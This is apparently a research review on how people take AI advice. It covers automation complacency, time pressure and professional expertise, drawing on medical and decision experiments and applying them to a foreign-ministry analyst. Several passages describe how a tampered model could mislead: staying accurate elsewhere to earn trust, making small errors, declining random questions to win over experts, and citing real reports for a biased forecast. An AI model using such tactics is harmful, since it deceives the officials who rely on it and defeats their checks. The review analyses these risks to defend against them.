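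Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern in reasoning tests, where people with a lower need for cognition (those who enjoy hard thinking less) were more likely to accept an AI's answers uncritically. Biswas and colleagues, however, found that need for cognition did not predict whose ratings of the AI stayed the same. Enjoying hard thinking may help people examine an argument without helping them track how reliable the adviser is.

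Self-reported expertise did not predict resistance. Students who claimed more knowledge of physics, logic or probability were more confident and more accurate on questions in those fields, but a model could talk them out of their answers just as easily. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) similarly reports that teams' skill at answering questions did not predict how well they used AI help. Strong teams tended to ignore good advice and weak teams tended to accept bad advice, while middling teams balanced these two errors best. Overall, the teams were more likely to miss correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

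The evidence on expertise is limited. Only 3% of the students' self-ratings were "advanced", and an undergraduate who reports advanced knowledge of probability is still far from a professional who uses it every day, so these ratings can't show whether professional expertise protects people. The students were about 21 on average and earned course credit whether or not they answered correctly. The fourth experiment used older adults, but it had no group without feedback. In all four experiments, participants had only five short conversations with the adviser, all in one sitting.

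Small financial incentives made people slightly less likely to seek bad AI advice in one experiment. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure visual details in films, on which the AI was almost always wrong. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and could decline to answer at no cost. These incentives reduced the average number of times they asked for the AI's advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six. Among participants with access to the AI, the incentives raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%. Participants without the AI got 28% right without incentives and 33% with them. In a later experiment with reminders of the stakes before every question, paid participants answered "I don't know" 8% of the time with the AI and 41% without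 it. Officials also need to be able to say that they don't know, though they have much more at stake than ten cents.

### The danger of a good record

Research on automation in aviation points to the same risk as the 67% result. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, put 40 people in a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose system varied.

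The constant group included people whose system was consistently poor, so this result shows the danger of predictability more than of accuracy. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency, or checking too little, overlaps with automation bias, and that neither simple practice nor instructions get rid of these problems.

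Attention is part of the explanation. When people in the simulator only had to monitor the system, they caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. When people have other work to do, checking a machine that is nearly always right seems like wasted effort. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

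But even a perfectly attentive person would struggle, because it makes sense to defer to a model with a good record. Suppose the analyst is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, the model is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions they will disagree on 320, and the model will be right on 285 of those. She should usually defer, but if she always does, she will accept the model's errors on the other 35. Both will be wrong on another 15 questions, and she can't catch those errors by disagreeing. If the model's accuracy rises to 99%, she will be right in only seven of 304 disagreements, so she would have to investigate about 43 to find one model error.

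### Why foreign policy teaches so slowly

The students in the feedback groups saw the correct answer immediately after each conversation. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in ordinary life may come late, depend on many causes or never come, as with political questions that nobody ever settles. Foreign policy and intelligence work have all three problems.

A single outcome is also weak evidence about the quality of a probability forecast. Suppose the analyst thinks a ceasefire has a 40% chance of collapsing within three months, and the model's estimate is 70%. If the ceasefire holds, the evidence favours her by only two to one, because her estimate implied a 60% chance of that outcome and the model's implied 30%. If her estimates are right and the same disagreement recurs, it will take about 16 ceasefires on average before the evidence favours her by 20 to one. At one ceasefire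 every three months, that is four years, and the ministry will probably have replaced the model by then.

The outcomes are often ambiguous too. Two weeks of shelling might count as a collapse of the ceasefire or as a violation it survived, and someone who trusts the model can choose the reading that makes it right. The forecast can also change the outcome. If the ministry sends mediators because the model predicted collapse and the ceasefire then holds, the prediction may have been wrong, or the mediators may have prevented the collapse. In intelligence work, officials may never learn whether a forecast was right. A rival government's intentions might become known only when its archives open, if they ever do, and an attack that never happened might have been deterred, postponed or never planned.

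A ministry can give analysts faster feedback by asking the model questions whose answers will be known within days and showing them how often it has been right. That should expose a generally inaccurate model. But someone who wanted to mislead the ministry about a particular ceasefire could leave the model accurate on everything else, and its good record would give analysts more reason to believe it about the ceasefire.

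## Does time pressure make people follow advice more?

An analyst who has learned to doubt her AI model still needs time to check its answers, and in a crisis she may not have it. If shelling starts at dawn and the minister wants an assessment by eight o'clock, she might pass on the model's answer almost unexamined, or she might be too busy to read it and rely on what she already thought.

There are good reasons to expect time pressure to make people follow advice more, and good reasons to expect the opposite. Hurried people reason worse and use less of the available information, so they should be more inclined to let a machine do the reasoning. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) connects this to anchoring. People often start from the first answer they see and then adjust away from it, which takes effort. If they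 run out of time, they end up too close to that first answer, which can be an AI's recommendation.

But weighing advice also takes time. Someone who already has an answer must read the advice, compare it with her own reasons and decide whether to switch, while keeping her answer takes no extra time. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), people looking for bone fractures in X-rays took longer to respond when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm. If they spent the extra time deciding whether to believe the advice, a deadline would leave them less time to do so.

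### Sick aliens and a 60-second clock

Swaroop and colleagues tested the first prediction with a game in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine earned a full point, an acceptable second-best earned half a point, and the rest were wrong. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short reason. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 70%.

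In the second of two experiments, 316 people played for 20 minutes. About half of them saw a clock that counted down 60 seconds for each alien. The clock only turned red at zero, so people could take longer. Some people saw the AI's advice straight away. Others had to answer first, then saw the advice and had another 20 seconds to reconsider.

| Help from the AI | Score (no clock / clock) | Seconds per alien (no clock / clock) | Followed wrong or second-best advice (no clock / clock) |
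|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | |
| Advice shown first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

When people saw the advice first, time pressure raised the share of poor recommendations they followed by 18 percentage points. When they had to answer before seeing the advice, the rise was smaller and uncertain. Part of the 18-point rise may be coincidental agreement with the AI, because people who saw the advice first didn't record an answer of their own beforehand. Time pressure made unaided people worse at the puzzles, so hurried people would presumably have picked the AI's wrong medicine more often even without seeing its advice.

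Time pressure lowered scores by only three points among people who had the AI, compared with 15 among people working alone. Relying on the AI was also a good strategy in this game. At the average speeds in the table, a hurried player who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points, while one who answered first would treat about 22 aliens and earn about 17. That extra speed would help a clinic with a long queue, but a minister deciding whether to evacuate an embassy has only one case and gains nothing from a method that gets through more.

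People who followed a lot of poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten. In an exploratory analysis of hard, timed puzzles given to players who got a mixture of both formats, these heavier followers scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other players did about equally well either way, so requiring everyone to answer first would slow some people down without improving their scores.

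### A deadline on second thoughts

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Cao, Gomez and Huang had participants solve spatial puzzles and estimate how many objects they could see. Participants answered once without help, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers varied the time limits for the first and final answers independently, while most experiments combine the two.

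Giving people less time for their first answer had no consistent effect across tasks on how much they followed the AI. The time for the final answer mattered more. People who had less time to consider the AI's suggestion were less likely to follow it. Participants also tended to keep their first answers.

These results are compatible with those from the alien game if hurried people stick with whichever answer they already have, which is the AI's when the advice comes first and their own when they have already committed to one. If so, an analyst who consults the model before forming a view would become easier to sway as the deadline approaches, while one who has already drafted her assessment would become harder to sway, even when the model is right.

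One experiment doesn't fit this rule neatly. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people tried to spot fake reviews and gave a first answer before they saw the AI's advice. Time pressure still seems to have made them rely on the advice more, but they were worse at judging when to follow it. They were less likely to switch answers when they were wrong and the AI was right, and less likely to keep their own when they were right and the AI was wrong. Their accuracy fell as a result.

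### Can a hurried person check the advice?

A person in a hurry can use advice safely without trusting it if checking an answer is quicker than finding one. This was partly true of the alien puzzles, where a player could confirm that a recommended medicine fitted the rules without working through all the others. But second-best recommendations also passed that check, because it couldn't show whether another medicine would have been better. Similarly, an analyst with ten minutes might confirm that the reports the model cites do point to a collapse, but not have time to look for reports that point the other way.

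Checking a machine's advice can also take as long as doing the job without it. If a machine marks a suitcase as safe, a security officer can only confirm that by searching the entire X-ray. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people had either 9 or 4.5 seconds to screen each luggage X-ray. People did worse at the faster pace whether or not they had automated help, and those with help agreed with many of its incorrect recommendations.

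*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for the opposite point, listing it among findings that people rely on automation less when time is short. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people can accept a lot of bad advice with or without time pressure and still follow the machine less often when they are rushed.

Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in which people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting a machine's suggestions. Participants caught fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

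A forecast is harder to check than any of these. The analyst can't find out before eight o'clock whether the ceasefire will hold. She can check the facts behind the model's answer, but getting from those facts to a probability of 70% takes judgment, and the only quick way to test that judgment is to estimate the probability herself.

### When following more is the right response

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, which pathologists routinely do by eye. Each expert assessed 20 images without AI. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they worked against a time limit on half of the images.

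The AI made the experts more accurate overall and offset some of the damage from the time limit. In about 7% of cases, though, an expert abandoned a correct assessment because of wrong advice from the AI. The time limit didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Statistically, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate, and the AI's influence grew under the time limit.

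An earlier paper on the same experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), reports average reliance of 0.49 without the time limit and 0.55 with it, on a 0 to 1 scale like the weight on advice. Like the participants of Cao and colleagues, these experts had given their own answers first, but they had done so two weeks earlier, which is long enough to forget 20 percentages. They saw the AI's number without a fresh answer of their own, so their situation was closer to that of the people who saw the advice first.

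The pathologists could have been right to increase the weight they gave the AI's advice from 0.49 to 0.55. A deadline makes people's errors larger but doesn't affect the AI's, so the best weight on the AI's advice increases. If 0.49 was the correct weight without a deadline, a deadline that raised the pathologists' error variance by about 27% would justify the increase.

The same reasoning applies to the analyst at dawn. When she has half an hour instead of a day, her own estimate is worse but the model's is just as good, so it makes sense for her to defer to it more, as long as the model is honest. But if someone has tampered with the model, a hidden bias can do more damage in an emergency because she has good reason to rely on it more.

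Haste may also have made the pathologists less selective about which advice they followed. Without a time limit, they stayed closer to the AI's estimate when it resembled their own mistaken estimate. This form of confirmation bias weakened under the time limit, although their overall reliance on the AI rose. The researchers had expected the time limit to strengthen the bias.

### A head start for the adviser's answer

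Psychologists often explain quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision between two answers as a running tally of evidence. Every moment adds a little evidence, some of it misleading, so the tally wanders, but on average it drifts towards the answer that the evidence supports. Each answer has a threshold, and the person gives the answer whose threshold the tally reaches first. People in a hurry set the thresholds closer together, so they decide on less evidence.

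Advice can affect the tally in two ways. It can move the starting point, giving the adviser's answer a head start before the person has looked at anything. It can also change the drift rate, for instance by making her pay more attention to evidence that supports the advice. The head start stays the same size however long she looks, but the effect of a changed drift rate grows with time.

A simplified example shows why the difference matters. A woman has to judge whether a screen contains more white squares or more black ones. The right answer is white, but an adviser tells her it is black. Without the advice, her tally of the evidence would start at 0 and move towards white by an average of 1 point per second. Random error in the tally grows with the square root of the time, so its standard deviation is 2 points after one second and 6 points after nine. When the time is up, she gives whichever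 answer the tally favours. In one version of the example, the advice gives black a head start of 1 point. In the other, it halves the speed at which her tally moves towards white.

| Time to look | Wrong without advice | Wrong if advice moves the start | Wrong if advice halves the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31% | 50% | 40% |
| 9 seconds | 7% | 9% | 23% |

After one second, the head start exactly cancels the evidence she has gathered, so she can only guess. After nine seconds, the evidence is worth nine points and the head start is still worth one, so the head start adds only two percentage points to her error rate. The slower rate does more harm after nine seconds than after one. More time should therefore protect people from bad advice if advice mainly moves their starting point, but it may not help if advice mainly changes how they read the evidence.

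*Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, fitted this model to real decisions. In the study, 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human adviser. The advice was right 60% or 80% of the time, and people had either enough time or too little. Advice mainly shifted the model's starting point. The pull towards the adviser's answer was generally stronger when the advice was more accurate and when time was short, as the first prediction suggests.

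When people had enough time, they tended to go against the weaker AI's answers. Time pressure reduced this tendency but didn't make people rely more on the better AI. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate.

The greater influence of starting points under time pressure can't explain why aversion to the AI fell. A starting bias against the AI should matter more when people are rushed, just as a bias towards it does, but the bias itself shrank. Perhaps people need time to remember that they distrust a source. If so, a rushed analyst might forget to apply well-founded doubts about her model. In the experiment, however, the aversion was a mistake, because advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than a coin toss. People who leaned against it were ignoring useful information, and time pressure made them do so less.

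*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, found no effect of time pressure. In a game, 71 people decided whether to trust another player with money after seeing that player's recent moves and a recommendation, supposedly from ChatGPT or another participant. They followed the recommendation about 42% of the time, with or without a timer and whichever adviser they believed it came from.

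That result is weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference. The study had fewer participants than the planned 104, and its estimates are consistent with a change of around six percentage points in either direction. Nearly all the participants were aged 18 to 24. The timed rounds always came second, so practice could have cancelled out the effect of the timer. Voorter also points out that the result conflicts with *Unveiling users' algorithm trust* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that time pressure made people follow an AI's advice more. Both theses are student work, and van Rossum's result in particular needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

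### Ten minutes with seven documents

The drift-diffusion model suits choices that take seconds, but briefing a minister involves reading conflicting documents and writing an argument. The closest experiment to that is *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), which asked 393 Americans to imagine sitting on a city council. A company that had polluted the water supply was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

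Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay. Earlier trials had shown that 10 minutes was too little. Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o throughout, some only in the first third, some only in the last third and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

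| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third only | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People given 10 minutes did best if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes did best if they began alone. This reversal was statistically clear overall, but the differences between individual groups with 30 minutes could each be due to chance.

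People who started with the chatbot made poor use of the extra 20 minutes. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that didn't come from the chatbot. With more time, people who worked alone at first or throughout added about two such arguments. People who had the chatbot from the start added almost none, even if they lost access after ten minutes and had another 20 to think for themselves. Among people with 30 minutes, those with constant access also remembered fewer of the documents than those without the chatbot and were worse at judging which sources to trust (34% correct compared with 44%).

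The researchers never saw this chatbot misrepresent a document in their tests, but a biased one would probably have had the most influence over the people who used it first, because they added so little of their own. Making officials think before they consult a model seems wise when they have half an hour, but when they have ten minutes it may leave them with a worse briefing, because they get the model too late for it to be useful. In the experiment, over a third of the people who got the chatbot for the last third of their ten minutes couldn't use it effectively.

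### Crises that last for days

A real crisis can last a week. An analyst may have hours for an assessment, far longer than any of these experiments allowed, but she has to produce many of them while messages pile up and the stakes rise. Overload, stress and fatigue can all change how she uses advice, and a countdown clock reproduces them poorly.

The evidence is strongest for overload. In the 1993 flight simulator experiments, people missed the automated system's failures mainly when they also had to fly. Rosbach and colleagues note that most research links automation bias to doing several tasks at once, though it also occurs with a single task. People may also ask machines for help more often as their workload grows. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people plan missile strikes by matching missiles to missions, then tightened the schedule towards the end. People then used the automated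 planner more often, which doesn't necessarily mean they accepted more of its proposals, and their way of solving the problem didn't clearly change.

Stress could also make people follow advice less. It narrows attention and reduces available working memory, which may make people cling to what they already believe. Rosbach and colleagues describe research by Ask and Granhag in which criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on their existing beliefs and less on outside information. Similar work on software testers found no significant effect. If an official behaved like the investigators, a model would have difficulty swaying her in a crisis unless it had shaped her beliefs beforehand.

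High stakes don't reliably make people use advice better. In the fake review experiment, participants who were threatened with losing money spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the AI's advice than those who weren't. But they used the advice less appropriately, and their overall accuracy was lower.

Salatino and colleagues studied decisions closer to those in a military crisis, though each took only seconds. In their experiment, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone pilots and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with an AI's recommendation. In the morally difficult scenarios, where attacking could harm civilians and holding back could endanger allied troops, participants attacked about 60% of the time. The researchers report no effect of the time limit or the AI on how often participants attacked,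 and they did not report how often participants followed the AI.

People did feel slightly less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and at 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15. They still felt largely responsible in every case. The differences matter if officers who feel less responsible also check less, but the experiment didn't test that.

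These experiments provide almost no evidence about fatigue, because the alien doctors worked for only 20 minutes and the essay writers for at most 30. To save effort, a tired analyst on the third night of a crisis might accept the model's answer, or she might repeat the assessment she wrote on the first day.

Habits formed under time pressure may also outlast it. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without time pressure. The pressure made no reliable difference to how often they followed poor advice. The researchers traced this to the order of the blocks, since people who had already worked under time pressure kept working quickly after it was removed. The experiment measured this over only minutes, but an analyst who spends a week pasting the model's summaries into urgent briefings could easily keep doing so after the crisis,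 when she has time to read the reports herself.

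## Does expertise protect professionals from bad AI advice?

An official with no time to check a model's answer has to rely on what she already knows. Years of work on a region should help her spot a bad answer, but they might also make her too confident to look for one. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong AI advice and measured how much worse they did.

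### Three kinds of expertise

"Expert" can mean someone who knows the subject, someone who understands AI, or someone senior. An official can be any one of these without being the others.

An analyst who knows her subject may notice when a model gets the date of an offensive wrong or leaves out the most important commander. She also starts with a firm view, so she is harder to persuade. But this also makes her harder to correct when she is wrong, and she may skim a fluent paragraph about her own field that a newcomer would read carefully.

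Someone familiar with AI knows that models invent sources and that a confident tone is little evidence of accuracy. In the conspiracy experiments of Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. But people who routinely use a model that is usually right can also start checking it less, as they did with automation in the flight simulator.

Senior officials remember past crises and have enough standing to disagree with an AI. But they work mainly from other people's drafts, so a head of department who never uses a chatbot may still sign a memo whose main argument came from one.

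Most experiments can't separate experience from rank. A radiologist with 15 years' experience, for example, has seen more scans than a trainee and also holds a higher post.

### Radiologists and wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

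In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists, ten early in their training and ten near the end. The trainees read written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and decided what to do next. In half of the assessments, the estimate was deliberately wrong, typically by about 40 percentage points.

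*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used real errors made by a commercial AI product. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) in 20 patients, including ten in whom the software had flagged something harmless. Each radiologist assessed every patient once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart.

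| Task and measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: correct ratings with right advice, then with wrong advice | 80%, 20% | 82%, 46% |
| Breast scan reports: correct decisions with right advice, then with wrong advice | 77%, 45% | 91%, 89% |
| Brain scans: false alarms rated "certainly not" an aneurysm without AI, then with AI | 63%, 23% | 63%, 63% |

Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice in all three experiments, but by very different amounts. The senior trainees and the most experienced aneurysm readers were almost unaffected, while very experienced mammogram readers still misread more than half of the cases in which the advice was wrong. A study of radiographers, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a smaller difference, with wrong AI feedback lowering accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified staff.

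The samples were small, with only three radiologists at each level of experience in the aneurysm study. Researchers also choose how often the advice is wrong, so these experiments measure how people respond to errors, not how much harm a working system does. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung diagnosis that left the system's own errors in place. Pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of observations. That rate depends on both how often the system is wrong and how readily pathologists follow it.

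### Doctors trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

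Doctors offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores average all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the doctors offered flawed recommendations scored about 28 points lower on the three with errors. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

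The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial does show that doctors can still make many errors after 20 hours of training.

Doctors did better when they were told which AI answers to doubt than when they were left to rely on their training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

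This test favoured the traffic light, because other models will usually disagree with an error planted in one model's answer. They would be less likely to catch ChatGPT's own mistakes, since different companies' models tend to make the same ones, as Spiro found with forecasts. But planted errors are what matter to a ministry worried about sabotage, and comparing several models is an easy way to look for them.

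### Investors who call themselves experts

Doctors' questions usually have a right answer, but Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, studied a choice with several reasonable answers. They asked 240 Americans with stock market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. GPT-5.4 then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, regardless of the participant's view, and participants ranked the companies again. Overall, 47% changed their ranking.

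The researchers then compared the 152 people who called themselves beginners or intermediate investors with the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. They used a stricter standard for statistical significance because, with 15 outcomes, some differences would probably look significant by chance.

| Outcome | Less expert | More expert | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 5.14 | 4.29 | Yes |
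| Gain in confidence (100-point scale) | 8.8 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Changed their ranking | 52.0% | 38.6% | No |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 1.40 | 0.96 | No |
| Shift in willingness to invest, towards the AI's view (at most 200) | 31.7 | 20.3 | No |

The less expert investors felt more influenced and ended up more confident. They also seemed to move further, but none of the differences in actual movement were statistically significant after the correction. Rahman and colleagues conclude that expertise predicted susceptibility, which is a stronger claim than these results support. All the measures of movement differ in the same direction, but they describe the same few decisions, so they aren't independent evidence.

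People's sense of being influenced can't fill that gap, since it was unreliable in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots.

The more expert investors also rated the AI as more ethical and sincere (5.46 versus 4.75 on a scale from 0 to 7). So if they did move less, it probably wasn't because they suspected its motives.

### When the AI sometimes declines to answer

People who consider themselves experts may also turn down good advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants answered, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. For one group, the AI advised on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise when it judged its input useful, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed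 only "No advice available."

The researchers had in fact chosen those two decisions at random. All the AI's advice was sound, and nobody found out whether their answers were right. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice. The table shows how often people switched to the recommended option. "Self-rated experts" are the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
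|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups responded significantly differently when the AI sometimes declined to advise, although the small drop among the non-experts could be due to chance. Rejecting the advice was often harmless, because each question had two good answers and many people had already chosen one. But even when their initial answer was poor, self-rated experts whose AI always advised took its advice only 41% of the time after the first few decisions, compared with 67% for those whose AI sometimes declined.

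Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts tire of weighing advice against their own judgment, and that they got a rest when the AI declined to give any. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined. But the researchers estimate that lower effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

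How skilled people thought they were predicted how they responded to the silences, but their actual accuracy before seeing advice did not. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who claimed more knowledge of a subject were no harder to talk out of their answers.

The random silences made self-rated experts more receptive to the advice without improving it. Someone who tampered with a ministry's model could exploit this by making it decline a few questions, so that confident analysts would take its other answers more seriously. Nobody has yet tested whether the silences also make experts more receptive to bad advice.

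### Do experts discern better or just move less?

Professionals who lose little accuracy to wrong advice may be ignoring the AI rather than recognizing its mistakes. The mammogram and breast scan experiments compared people who had right advice with people who had wrong advice. A doctor who ignored the AI completely would have been equally accurate with either, and so would have looked resistant to bad advice while gaining nothing from good advice.

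In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians assessed children's records with help from an AI tool. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the tool was right and never when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right 56% and 67% of the time, respectively, which suggests that they mostly relied on their own judgment. The percentages imply that only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, so the evidence is weak.

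The breast scan experiment provides better evidence of discernment, because the trainees also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The senior trainees' median rating was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while the junior trainees' medians were 4 and 3. But someone who knows the subject can easily spot an error of 40 points, and a skilled saboteur would choose a smaller one.

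It is unclear whether experienced doctors gain as much from a model's help as less experienced ones do. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a model helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but gave specialists no significant benefit. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 intermediate and senior doctors and found no significant difference between the two levels in the effect of a model's help, but the study may have been too small to detect one.

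In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how doctors responded to both good and bad advice. The 46 dermatology doctors in the study answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with the sources it cited. Nearly half of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. The bad advice came from mistakes the model made itself, rather than errors planted by the researchers.

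The doctors adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and abandoned the right answer 35% of the time when they had it and the model was wrong. They could clearly tell good advice from bad to some extent, and the model raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The doctors followed both right and wrong advice less often than the psychology students whom Jones and colleagues tested without feedback. But the gap between how often they adopted right and wrong answers was about the same, at 29 percentage points for the doctors and 33 for the students. The students discussed trick questions with a chatbot, so the tasks were too different for a firm conclusion. Still, the comparison fits the idea that expertise makes people less likely to follow advice without making them much better at judging when to follow it.

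The doctors' resistance also depended on the model's citations. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The doctors rated the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because they had already accepted the model's answer. A biased model could mislead an analyst in the same way by citing a real report that seems to back its forecast.

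The format of the advice may matter as much as the expert's experience. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave diagnoses from GPT-4 to 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the list's top answer in at least 63% of cases. Those who saw a single diagnosis, or step-by-step reasoning, gave the wrong answer in no more than 31%. GPT-4 made different errors in each format, which may explain part of the gap.

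Step-by-step reasoning also raised the radiologists' overall accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI help, perhaps because it gave them something to check. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations of its reasoning.

### Why medicine may flatter expertise

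A radiologist can check the AI's answer against the scan in front of her, so if it flags a healthy artery, she can see the evidence that it is wrong. It is harder for an analyst to check an AI's forecast about a ceasefire, because her reports don't show what will happen in three months and the AI may have selected which ones she reads.

Radiologists also learn from large numbers of similar cases, while an analyst may see only a handful of comparable ceasefires in a career. Doctors often never learn whether their diagnoses were right, as Wolczynski and colleagues point out, so the difference in feedback is smaller than it seems. But medical training can draw on past cases with known answers, which much of intelligence work lacks.

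The scoring of these experiments also favours experienced participants. In both the breast scan and aneurysm experiments, two specialists decided the right answers. Radiologists learn with experience to judge scans as such specialists do, which gave the experienced participants an advantage. That advantage would disappear if the specialists' shared view were wrong, as the consensus of senior people in foreign policy sometimes is.

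Ignoring a model's advice is a good policy only for people who are right more often than the model. Suppose a radiologist is right in 90% of cases and an honest model in 80%. She does better by ignoring the model than by always following it. But if an analyst is right in about 60% of her forecasts and the model in about 75%, ignoring it leaves her about 15 percentage points less accurate than always following it would. Ignoring the model would still protect her if it were sabotaged, but she would give up that extra accuracy whenever it was honest.

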